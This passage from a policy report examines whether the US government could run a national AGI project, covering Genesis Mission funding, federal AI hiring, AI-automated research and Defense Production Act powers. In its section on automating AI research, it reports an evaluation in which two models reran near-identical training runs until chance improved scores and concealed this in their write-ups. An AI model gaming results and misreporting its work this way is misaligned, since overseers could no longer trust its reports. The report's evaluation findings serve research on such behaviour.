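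IFP's account partly supports him. IFP found that most of the money came from the department's ordinary budget or from funds that laboratories set aside for their own research. But the 2025 reconciliation law gave the department $150 million in new money for civilian AI research and another $115 million for its nuclear weapons agency.

In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Zhang (2026) writes that Gil has rejected reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as diversion. If an office keeps its budget but has to spend more of it on AI projects, Gil could say that nobody has taken its money, but a physicist whose work doesn't use AI would still have less funding to apply for.

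The administration's budget proposal for fiscal 2027 gave scientists reason to worry. It would cut the Office of Science by 13%, to $7.1 billion, while creating a separate $1.2 billion budget for a new Office of AI and Quantum, which would coordinate Genesis.

### What happened in Congress?

The $1.2 billion would mainly have paid to operate Lux, Equinox and Solstice and upgrade the laboratories' infrastructure, with some for quantum computing, according to *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026). The administration planned to take the money from unspent funds that Congress had approved for hydrogen energy in 2021, so it would not have increased the department's main budget.

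Both chambers rejected the idea. The House Appropriations Committee left the transfer out of its bill, though its summary, *Committee Approves FY27 Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act*, lists support for the Genesis Mission among the bill's achievements. In November the Senate committee released a draft that would allow up to about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices of the department. That would pay for about three and a half days of OpenAI's computing at the company's planned rate of spending for 2026.

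Gil told Wilkinson "we are limited by funding" and said he had no bigger priority than Congress. He calls Genesis a ten-year effort and wants Congress to write it into law so that it can survive a change of president. The next president can cancel an executive order in a day.

Congress has not passed a regular 2027 budget for the department. The department has been running on a stopgap law that holds spending at 2026 levels and expires on 11 December 2026. On 7 December Congress still had not agreed on what would follow. Senate leaders wanted to combine government funding with the defence bill and other legislation in one huge package, while House leaders reportedly preferred a separate funding bill (Rosenberg 2026, *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown*).

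The most likely result was another stopgap funding bill. The White House had suggested one lasting until 31 March, and some Democrats wanted one ending in February (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). Either would probably keep Genesis's funding near its 2026 level for several more months. Without an agreement, federal funding would lapse for the third time that year.

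This is a poor sign for a state-run AGI laboratory. Congress refused to move $1.2 billion to Genesis that it had already approved for something else, even though Genesis has the President's support and both parties have historically supported applying AI to the laboratories' work. A project on the Manhattan Project's scale would need a hundred times as much every year. Congress might act differently if the administration asked for an AGI project outright, but its treatment of Genesis suggests that the comparison with the bomb does little by itself to win funding.

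### A customer with useful assets

Genesis is much closer to a customer of the AI companies than to a competitor. Its research teams get access to what the department calls "advanced AI models and software made available through industry partners". OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia are among the companies that have signed agreements with it. Its consortium had grown to about 70 organisations by November 2026.

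The companies are giving the mission much of what it uses in return for access to the department's data, expertise and facilities, so "customer" is slightly misleading. They have pledged $2.5 billion, more than five times what the Senate draft would provide, although they may be valuing their models at the prices they charge customers, which could be well above the cost of running them. If the companies withdrew, Genesis would lose its best general-purpose models and a large part of its computing.

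The department does pay for some model-building. Its first awards included $30 million for Argonne to lead a group developing scientific AI models (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). In May 2026 it brought in Reflection AI, a start-up that develops open-weight models (MeriTalk, *Genesis Mission*). In August it launched a Genesis Open Models Initiative, listed on the mission's main page (Department of Energy, 2025, *The Genesis Mission*).

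These efforts could be valuable without leading to AGI. IFP expects that general-purpose models won't be enough for many of the 26 problems, so specially built ones will be needed. These would be specialised tools, such as a model that predicts how a reactor behaves, and the funding is far too small to train a frontier model. IFP advises the department to think carefully before building any model that industry could build, and to consider coordinating others' computing efforts instead of leading alone.

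Genesis could still make a later AGI project easier to start. The department is learning how to write agreements with AI companies, connect their models to secret data and share computers with them. In 2025 OpenAI and Los Alamos agreed to run OpenAI's models on Venado, one of the laboratory's supercomputers, for research on nuclear security. That year the department also chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge, for private AI data centres and power plants to supply them.

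Under a merger or a contracting programme, the laboratories could provide guarded land, classified networks, experienced computing staff and a place to test dangerous capabilities, while the companies trained the models. A state-run project would get the same help, but it would also have to find several times the laboratories' planned computing power and build a frontier research team, which the laboratories do not have.

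## Could the government hire the people?

The government employs very few people who could build a frontier model, and it couldn't hire many more under its ordinary rules. Low pay is the most obvious obstacle, though Congress could remove it fairly cheaply. Getting foreign researchers cleared for secret work and persuading company researchers to join would be harder.

A project might not need many researchers. Scientists were a small minority on the Manhattan Project, and Aschenbrenner imagined a core team of a few hundred for an AGI project. But most of the people it would want already work for the leading AI companies, which can give them far more chips than the national laboratories could.

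### Where new AI researchers go

In 2010, universities and companies in the United States and Canada hired about the same number of new AI PhDs. By 2022, companies were hiring more than three times as many as universities. The figures below come from a survey of computing departments reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The government column is the total minus the other two columns.

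| Year | Industry | Universities | Government | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 49% |
| 2016 | 134 | 63 | 4 | 67% |
| 2021 | 195 | 84 | 2 | 69% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65% |

Between 2010 and 2024, 2,263 of these graduates went into industry and about 77 into government. Nine joined the government in 2024, the most in any of those years.

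Industry's share of graduates has fallen since 2022, mainly because universities took 66 of the 80 additional graduates. Stanford HAI sees this as evidence against a "brain drain" from universities. The shift helps the government a little, because agencies can borrow professors more easily than company researchers.

The survey covers only a few hundred AI specialists a year. The wider pool is much larger. About 6,000 people earned American doctorates in AI-related software fields in 2024. A project could train some of them, but people mostly learn to manage a frontier training run by working at the AI companies, because few universities have the chips to teach it and the companies keep their methods secret.

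### Could the government match their pay?

The General Schedule, the pay scale for most white-collar federal employees, stops at $197,200 in 2026. With special approval, an agency can pay someone in a critical post as much as a cabinet secretary, about $253,000.

AI companies pay far more than the government. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. That summer, Meta reportedly offered one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years, a yearly average more than 300 times the General Schedule maximum. Very few people get offers like that, and much of the money comes in shares that could lose value. But even an ordinary researcher at a leading company would usually take a large pay cut to join the government.

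A crash programme could afford to close the pay gap. Hiring 500 researchers at an average of $10 million a year would cost $5 billion, about 4% of what the programme would spend each year if it matched the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP. The difficulty is political, because members of Congress would have to defend paying hundreds of people an average of 25 times the President's salary.

The project could also avoid the federal pay scale by hiring through a contractor. The University of California employed the scientists at Los Alamos, and contractors still employ most of the national laboratories' staff. A contractor can set its own salaries, but under most cost-reimbursement contracts the government will cover only about $670,000 a year per person. Agency heads can make narrow exceptions to this limit for scientists and engineers whose skills they need. A broad exception for AI researchers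 would be legally awkward, but much easier than rewriting the civil service pay system.

### How many people has the government lost?

Federal science agencies lost staff unusually fast in 2025. Zhang (2026) reported in *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* that the number of federal employees in the physical sciences fell by 12% in a year, compared with 8% from 1998 to 2024.

| Organisation | Fall in staff |
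|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | Over 30% |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | 17% |
| Department of Energy, federal employees | 15% |
| Office of Naval Research | About 14% (more than 400 people) |
| Defense Department, all civilians | 10.7% (82,940 people) |

The Defense Department figure covers December 2024 to January 2026, while the others cover roughly the first year of Trump's second term. DefenseScoop (2026) took the Defense Department figure from a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor.

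Most of these people left without an ordinary layoff, many of them through a deferred resignation programme in which the administration kept paying employees for several months if they agreed to resign. The programme accounted for more than half of the departures at the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation. The Pentagon approved about 53,200 applications, according to GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026). Among federal IT and telecommunications staff, 8,910 people left through the programme and 435 through layoffs, MeriTalk reported. Such an offer is a poor way to select who leaves, because people with good prospects elsewhere have the most reason to accept.

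Agencies also replaced very few of those who left. New employees made up no more than 2% of staff at the science agencies that Zhang examined. A hiring freeze led the Pentagon to hire about 59,500 fewer civilians in 2025 than in recent years. The administration also fired many recent recruits still on probation. A court later ruled the firings illegal, but many of those recruits never got their jobs back.

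Few of the people who left were AI researchers. At the science agencies, the heaviest losses were in administration and programme management, the work of choosing projects and supervising contractors. A contracting programme like the one the congressional commission wants would need many people with these skills, and the Energy Department may already be short of them. It announced as many awards in the first quarter of 2026 as in all of 2025, but new spending activity then dropped sharply. FAS's *Ongoing DOE Staff Shortages Limit Trump Energy Priorities* suggests that staff shortages may have been the cause. The evidence is thin, because budget timing could produce the same pattern.

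### The Pentagon's technology offices

The Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) would be an obvious place to find people to help manage an AGI project, but by the spring of 2025 it had lost many of its leaders, including those in charge of analytics, acquisition and advanced command systems. One official told DefenseScoop that the office was "clearly in crisis" (*CDAO’s future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart*). Some people left through workforce cuts and others by choice. The office wouldn't disclose how many had taken resignation offers, so the size of the loss is unclear.

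The Pentagon also abolished the CDAO's chief technology officer position and moved the office, which had reported directly to the deputy secretary, under the department's research chief. Some analysts feared that AI work would get less attention, but Andrew Mapes, a senior official there, told Federal News Network that the change let the office move more quickly (*AI & Data Exchange 2026*, 2026).

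DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the office's chief, Douglas Matty, left in December 2025 after about eight months to work on the Golden Dome missile defence programme. His replacement, Cameron Stanley, came from the private sector, as did some of his team, according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The government can evidently still attract some technology experts when a cabinet secretary takes an interest, but Stanley was the office's fourth permanent head in about four years, and an AGI project would need steadier management.

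The Pentagon created the Defense Digital Service in 2015 to bring in people from Silicon Valley to fix urgent technical problems. In April 2025, 11 of its 14 employees planned to accept deferred resignation and its director was leaving too, according to TechRadar's *The entire Pentagon defense technology team is resigning*. They blamed pressure from the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting group that Elon Musk then led. The number of departures was small, but they closed a route into the Pentagon for the kind of recruit an AGI project would need.

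DARPA is harder to assess because GAO groups the Pentagon's smaller organisations together and gives no separate figure for it. The agency also expects turnover, since its programme managers serve for only a few years before returning to companies, universities or other parts of government. Six former managers who appeared on a podcast from DARPA (2026) had moved to places including Stanford, the Space Force, the satellite company Umbra and the defence technology firm Parry Labs. Six guests can't show how many people the agency loses to industry, but DARPA was designed for this kind of movement. An AGI project could use short terms too, although a laboratory that trains models needs more continuity than an agency that funds other people's research.

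The national laboratories largely escaped the federal workforce cuts because contractors employ their staff. The 15% fall in the Energy Department's workforce is therefore not evidence that Los Alamos or Oak Ridge lost 15% of their scientists. The laboratories could still lose people when their budgets fell, and the National Renewable Energy Laboratory laid off 114 in May 2025.

### Ways around normal hiring

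The government has several ways to bring in experts without putting them through the usual process:

- **Special hiring authority.** DARPA can appoint up to 140 scientists and engineers outside the normal rules. For five of those posts it can pay up to one and a half times a cabinet secretary's salary, or about $380,000.
- **Temporary exchanges.** Universities, non-profits and national laboratories can lend staff to federal agencies, and the National Science Foundation has often had a few hundred at a time. A separate Pentagon exchange, on a much smaller scale, takes company employees while their employers keep paying them.
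- **Reserve commissions.** In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels, including Meta's chief technology officer and OpenAI's chief product officer.
- **The US Tech Force.** The administration announced this programme in December 2025 with a target of about 1,000 recruits, mostly early in their careers, for two-year terms at roughly $150,000 to $200,000 a year.

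None of these routes was designed to staff a frontier laboratory. The Army's executives can give advice, but they serve for only a few weeks a year. The Tech Force is mainly meant to modernise government technology, and its target of 1,000 people is small compared with the nearly 83,000 civilians the Pentagon lost.

The exchange with companies looks most useful for an AGI project, because researchers could keep their salaries and shares. But a researcher whose wealth depends on OpenAI's success would have a conflict of interest when helping the government choose between OpenAI and Google. That would matter less if the companies merged and no longer competed for the work, but officials would still have to decide how much each company's shares were worth.

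### Citizenship and security clearance

Under a 1995 executive order, only American citizens can normally hold a security clearance. Foreigners with rare expertise can sometimes get limited access, though not to top secret information. Even for citizens, a top secret clearance took about eight months on average in 2025. If the project classified its main research, many of the country's best AI researchers couldn't join.

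The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers whose papers a leading AI conference accepted in 2022. Of those working at American institutions, 38% earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to where someone was born, and many foreign-born researchers have since become citizens. But in 2024, non-residents earned 55% of American doctorates in AI-related software fields, according to Stanford HAI. It expects the number of foreign graduates to fall because of the government's visa policies.

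The Manhattan Project relied on foreigners too. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, had fled Germany and become an American citizen only in 1941. Fermi was an Italian citizen when his team started the first reactor in Chicago, and became an American in July 1944. The government knew they came from enemy countries and let them do secret work on the bomb anyway. One of the Soviet spies at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs, was a German refugee who came with the British team, but two others, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, were born in New York.

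A president could relax the citizenship rule quickly because it comes from an executive order. The politics would be much harder than in 1943. Most of the émigrés at Los Alamos had fled governments the United States was fighting, while many Chinese researchers still have family in China, whose government could pressure them. A president who had announced a race against China would find it awkward to give hundreds of Chinese citizens access to the project's secrets, but excluding them might slow the project more than spies would.

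One solution would be to classify very little. The companies train frontier models with many foreign employees and without generally requiring clearances. A contracting programme could keep that arrangement and require clearances only for military applications and the most dangerous tests. This would be much harder to justify at a state-run laboratory on a guarded site, since supporters of that model usually want tight security above all.

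### Would company researchers agree to come?

The best-known refusal by technology workers was in 2018, over Google's contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and around a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons.

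Google had about 85,000 employees at the time, so roughly 5% signed, and almost nobody quit. The protest worked because the contract was small and Google's managers wanted to keep their staff happy. Google has been less accommodating since. In 2024 it fired about 50 people after sit-ins over a cloud computing contract with Israel, and in 2025 it dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons.

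AI researchers still object to some military work. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits on military use of its models. OpenAI's head of robotics resigned over the company's own agreement with the Pentagon. But most researchers stayed in their jobs. When Aiken, Kagan and Page surveyed a small group of American AI professionals for Georgetown University in 2020, more than three-quarters were positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded research.

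That survey asked about something much easier to accept than joining a national AGI project. Researchers might have to move to a remote site, stop publishing, accept surveillance and give up the chance to start their own company. People who would take a Pentagon grant might refuse these conditions.

They could also refuse together. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The employees had a rival employer ready to take them and a strong financial reason to want Altman back, so the episode doesn't show that they would resist the government. But it does suggest that a company might be of little use to the government without its staff's consent, because a forced merger could bring in the chips and model weights and still lose the people who know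 how to make the next model.

A frightening event could change their minds. Many scientists who joined the Manhattan Project disliked military work but feared a German bomb more. Some AI researchers might also prefer a government project if they thought competition between companies was dangerous. Recruitment would probably go best if the project let the companies' research teams stay together under leaders they already trusted, which is another advantage of working through contracts.

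### Could AI do the research instead?

If AI systems could do AI research by themselves, a project would need far fewer people, and salaries and clearances would matter much less. The evidence that they can do a large part of it has become much stronger in 2026.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In March 2025 that length was about an hour. Public models can now handle new, harder tasks of up to 27 hours, and the length is doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). On coding and optimisation, the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

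Research also involves deciding which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested this skill with eight open-ended research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and Claude interpreted the results. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task, from a pool of 24 recruited experts. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

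AI is already speeding up work inside a leading company. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators examined confidential evidence about the company's progress. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), they concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

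Epoch AI's results from the same month point the other way. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether models could invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. In the human researchers' method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access, and had to carry out the whole project, from first idea to final write-up.

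Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human method. Sol's method at first seemed to achieve 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower, and a fair comparison reduced this to 15%. Sol appeared to have copied older methods. Fable 5 found nothing useful. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced better scores, and their write-ups mostly concealed this. Newer models that had probably seen the paper during training still failed to match the human method, which suggests having the right idea wasn't enough.

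Differences between the tests help explain these results. In TasteVal, someone else had already chosen the questions and another agent did the coding, while Epoch's models had to do everything themselves. Epoch also compared its models with a published success, and many human researchers given the same 3,000 hours would probably have failed too. Epoch ran only one test, built around one paper, and newer models have since overtaken the ones it used. With efficiency doubling every three months, the result could be out of date by mid-2027.

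Still, other tests have found similar gaps. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. When Prime Intellect, an AI company, let several models run research projects on their own, none produced a fundamentally new method. Models learn fastest where a computer can check the answer, and it is much harder to check whether a research direction was a good choice.

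For now, AI mostly makes good researchers faster, which favours whoever already employs them. If AI doubled everyone's output, a company with 1,000 researchers would gain the equivalent of 1,000 more, while a government team of 50 would gain only 50. The government would also need experts to catch the kind of misleading results that Epoch found.

The project would also need the latest models. In a pilot study, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the results that people using the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours. A project whose classified network was one generation behind could lose nearly half its speed on similar work. The companies can use their new models before anyone else, and they guard what they learn. Anthropic removed from the published assessment most of the evidence that METR found most informative,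 to avoid helping other developers.

Full automation would change the government's position more. A government that had the weights of a capable enough model could run thousands of copies, none of which would need a salary or a visa. It would have to get those weights from a company, by agreement or by force, and would need many chips. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the recent doubling in speed rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power will hold research back, but that the shortage could still do so later. If it did, chips would matter more than researchers, and the companies would still be ahead of the government.

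## What legal powers could put AI companies under federal direction, and would Washington use them?

A president could use existing law to give a federal AI project priority for chips and to let rival AI companies work together. Forcing a company to train AGI would be much harder, and no current law clearly lets a president take over an AI company. Congress could grant that power if it paid the owners, but neither Congress nor the White House has shown much interest in this.

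### What does the Defense Production Act allow?

The most useful law for a national project is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, early in the Korean War, to direct industry towards military needs. In *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, the law professor Farber (2026) jokes that a truly socialist president would find the Act useful.

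The Act now gives the President four main powers. The original version also let the President requisition property, control prices and wages, settle labour disputes and restrict consumer credit, but Congress let those powers lapse in 1953.

**Priority orders.** A federal agency can attach a priority rating to a contract, which requires the supplier to fill that order before unrated ones. Most rated orders are rated DO. Orders rated DX come before those, and the defense secretary or deputy secretary must approve each programme that uses the DX rating. Only a few programmes have it at any time, such as ballistic missile submarines. The congressional commission wanted a DX rating for the whole "artificial intelligence ecosystem". That might defeat the purpose, because a top rating helps less when many orders carry it.

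**Allocation.** The President can also decide how much of a scarce material, service or facility goes to each use. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to hold back exports of masks and gloves. To control a material's general distribution, the President must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without causing real hardship in the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these findings as conditions for using priority powers at all, but the Defense Production Act requires them only for control of general distribution. Advanced chips would probably meet both conditions today.

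**Financing.** The government can make or guarantee loans, subsidise production and promise to buy what a factory makes. It could offer chip manufacturers a long purchase guarantee, for example, but the sums have been small. The Congressional Research Service counts at least $13.1 billion in appropriations for the Act since fiscal 2020, most of it for the pandemic. That is about a tenth of what the government would spend in one year at the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP. Subsidies and purchases worth more than $50 million to fix a single industrial shortage normally need an act of Congress, although the President can waive some of the rules in an emergency. *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for oil refineries, a typical recent use.

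Competitors can cooperate under a voluntary agreement that the government approves, and having followed it gives them a defense if someone later brings an antitrust case. The President must first find that conditions may pose "a direct threat to the national defense". Trump made a finding in those words in a June 2026 memorandum about munitions and supply chains, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. The Attorney General must also consult the chair of the Federal Trade Commission and conclude that no less anticompetitive approach would work.

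This last power could matter most to a national project. With an approved agreement, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google might be able to share research or divide up experiments without merging. But the government couldn't make them join, and the companies would have to trust each other with their most valuable secrets.

### The Act is about to expire

Most of the Defense Production Act expires on 11 December 2026. The stopgap law that funds the government until the same day moved the Act's expiry from 30 September (Congressional Record, 2026). A few provisions, including the rules on voluntary agreements, don't expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).

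Congress will probably extend the rest. The stopgap law passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). If Congress passes another stopgap, that bill could easily extend the Act for a short time too. But the Act lapsed for several weeks in October and November 2025.

The stopgap law is a bigger obstacle than the expiry date. It bars the Pentagon from starting any project that had no funding in fiscal 2026, and it similarly limits other agencies. A president could give an AGI project a DX rating now but would still have no money to place an order. Another stopgap would probably include the same restriction.

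A House bill would extend the Act to 2031 and narrow its priority powers. Presidents could use them only during a formally declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but by August the Senate had no matching bill. The change wouldn't stop a determined president, who can declare a national emergency by signing a proclamation.

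### How would a priority order for chips work?

Suppose the Pentagon wanted 100,000 Nvidia chips for a federal training centre, the number that the Energy Department plans for Solstice. If it had the money, the order would go roughly like this:

1. The defense secretary approves a DX rating for the project.
2. A contracting officer sends Nvidia an order with the rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement that the order is for national defence.
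3. Nvidia has ten working days to accept or reject it. Nvidia can't refuse just because Amazon or Meta ordered first. If it can't meet the delivery date, it has to offer the earliest date it can.
4. Nvidia delays other customers' deliveries where necessary. It also passes the rating on to its American suppliers, who must give the parts the same priority.
5. Nvidia delivers the chips, and the government pays the normal price.

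Customers whose orders were delayed would find it hard to win damages, because the Act protects companies from liability for what they do to comply with it. In 1976 a federal appeals court ruled that this protection could cover McDonnell Douglas, which had delivered airliners late to Eastern Air Lines because military orders came first during the Vietnam War.

An order of this size would cause little disruption. At an assumed $40,000 each, the chips would cost $4 billion, less than 4% of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales. A project with the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would be much more disruptive. Its hardware budget would equal nearly a quarter of Nvidia's annual data-centre sales, and the customers pushed back in the queue would include the companies closest to AGI.

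The rating also has no legal force abroad, so an American order couldn't make a factory in Taiwan produce more chips, although it would bind TSMC's plant in Arizona. The order could still give the government a larger share of the chips that Nvidia receives.

### Could the government make a company train a model?

The Act lets the President require anyone to accept a contract if the government finds them capable of carrying it out. Read literally, this might cover AI training. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) thinks a literal reading would also allow a government monopoly on computing power, but notes that people dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

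How easily a company could challenge a federal order probably depends on how much the order differs from what the company already sells. OpenAI sells access to its models, so an order that put the Pentagon ahead of other customers would be fairly ordinary. An order to develop a new model to the government's design would be much easier to challenge, because the Commerce Department's rules for rated orders let a supplier refuse orders for items it doesn't supply or services it doesn't perform.

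The same rule would help a company that refused to hand over its weights, since the leading companies generally sell access to their best models and keep the weights. But OpenAI has agreed to run its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, and a company that has installed a model on a government machine would find it harder to argue that it doesn't supply weights. The Act's definition of materials includes products and related technical information, which could cover weights, and an administration could also rewrite the Commerce Department's rules. No court has settled whether the government can use the Act to make a company hand over its weights.

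Even if the government won, the criminal penalty for wilfully disobeying an order would be at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine would be trivial for these companies, but the threat of prison might matter to their executives, and a judge could also order the company to comply. But good research is hard to compel. A judge could check whether Nvidia had delivered 100,000 working chips, but would find it much harder to decide whether a laboratory had put its best people on the government's training run or tried its most promising ideas. The researchers could also resign.

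A company might also object on free-speech grounds, arguing that how it trains a model to answer questions is a form of expression. That argument is untested too, and a lawsuit could use up months that a crash programme was meant to save.

### Could the government take a company over?

In April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The majority held that a president needs authority from the Constitution or from Congress to seize private property, and that Truman had neither. Congress had passed laws that allowed some seizures, but Truman had not used their procedures. In 1947, Congress had rejected a general power to seize companies during labour disputes.

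A president who seized an AI company today would arguably be in a weaker legal position than Truman was when he seized the steel mills in 1952, because the Defense Production Act then allowed the government to requisition property. Congress dropped that power in 1953.

The Selective Service Act of 1948 still lets the President seize a company's plant if the company refuses certain orders for the armed forces. Congress wrote this provision with factories in mind, and it covers only goods that Congress has authorised for the exclusive use of the armed forces or the nuclear weapons programme. Government lawyers could try to apply it to a data centre, but that would stretch the law a long way, partly because AGI would have many civilian uses.

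None of this prevents Congress from nationalising a company or allowing a president to do so. In December 1917 President Wilson took control of the railways under a law Congress had passed the year before. The government ran them until 1920 and paid their owners.

When the government takes private property, the Constitution requires it to pay "just compensation", usually the property's market value. In a 1984 case involving the chemical company Monsanto, the Supreme Court ruled that trade secrets can count as property under this rule. Model weights and unpublished training methods would very likely qualify.

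Compensating owners would make a state-owned project extremely expensive. Anthropic's $81 billion share offering covered only a small part of the company. Buying all of it would cost far more than the Manhattan Project did in its peak year, before any spending on training. Google's AI laboratory has no separately traded shares, so Google and the government could argue about its value for years. Federal direction without ownership would be much cheaper, which is one reason to expect a contracting programme or joint venture instead.

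### Other ways to gain influence

The government has several weaker tools that it could combine with the Defense Production Act.

| Tool | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency economic powers | The President can block dealings with foreign investors, customers or suppliers during an emergency with a foreign cause. | The law is aimed at foreign interests, and allows confiscation only of certain foreign property during armed conflict or after an attack. |
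| Classification | Officials can keep research secret if the government owns it, pays for it or controls it. | They can't classify research that a company does independently. |
| Invention secrecy orders | Officials can stop an inventor from publishing a patent application that might harm national security. | A company can avoid them by not applying for a patent. |
| Equity stakes | The government can buy shares, as it did with about 10% of Intel in 2025. | A small stake gives little control, and the government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. |
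| Golden shares | The government can veto some decisions without owning the company, as it can at US Steel. | The company has to agree. US Steel did so because its Japanese buyer needed federal approval. |

The biggest legal difference between AI and nuclear weapons is secrecy. In 1946 Congress made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone created it, even someone with no connection to the government. No equivalent law covers AI, so a president who wanted to classify the companies' own research would need a new law or the companies' consent.

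Federal contracts are the other obvious tool. They are much less drastic than seizure, but in 2026 the Pentagon used them to put heavy pressure on a leading AI company.

### What happened between the Pentagon and Anthropic?

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

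In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and demanded that the company accept the language within three days. The Pentagon threatened to declare Anthropic a risk to its supply chain or to invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company remove its limits on Claude's use. Amodei refused on 26 February, pointing out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

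The Pentagon chose the first option and never used the Act. Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Trump ordered the whole government to stop using the company's products. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department up to 180 days to remove the company's products, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later appeals court ruling.

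Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts and got different results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

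On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2 to 1 to uphold the other designation, which rested on a 2018 law about the security of government purchases. The majority read this law to cover the risk that anyone, whatever their motive, might manipulate a product so that it stops working. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch". The judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". They also rejected the retaliation claim, concluding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for its opinions.

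Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was meant for sabotage and similar deception, not for a supplier that openly limits how customers may use its product. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and being labelled a threat.

This gives the government considerable leverage in a contracting programme. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that defence contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Any company that wants federal work now has a strong reason to accept the Pentagon's terms, at least while the ruling stands. Bot Mutiny cites a WIRED report that appeals in the two cases could take years.

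But the government's leverage is mainly the power to refuse to buy. Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms for Claude even though it risked losing the contract and much other business, and its share offering in November still succeeded. The Pentagon lost access to one of the best models available. A national project that needed every leading company would do itself real damage by punishing one of them like this.

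The judges' point about retraining also applies to a takeover. If the Pentagon can't depend on an old version of Claude, a government that seized the weights would soon need the people who could train the next one.

### Does Washington want to take charge?

The Trump administration has been willing to intervene in business, buying shares in companies and using the Defense Production Act for minerals, energy and munitions. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for economic intervention. If the White House decided it needed a national AGI project, a belief in free markets probably wouldn't stop it.

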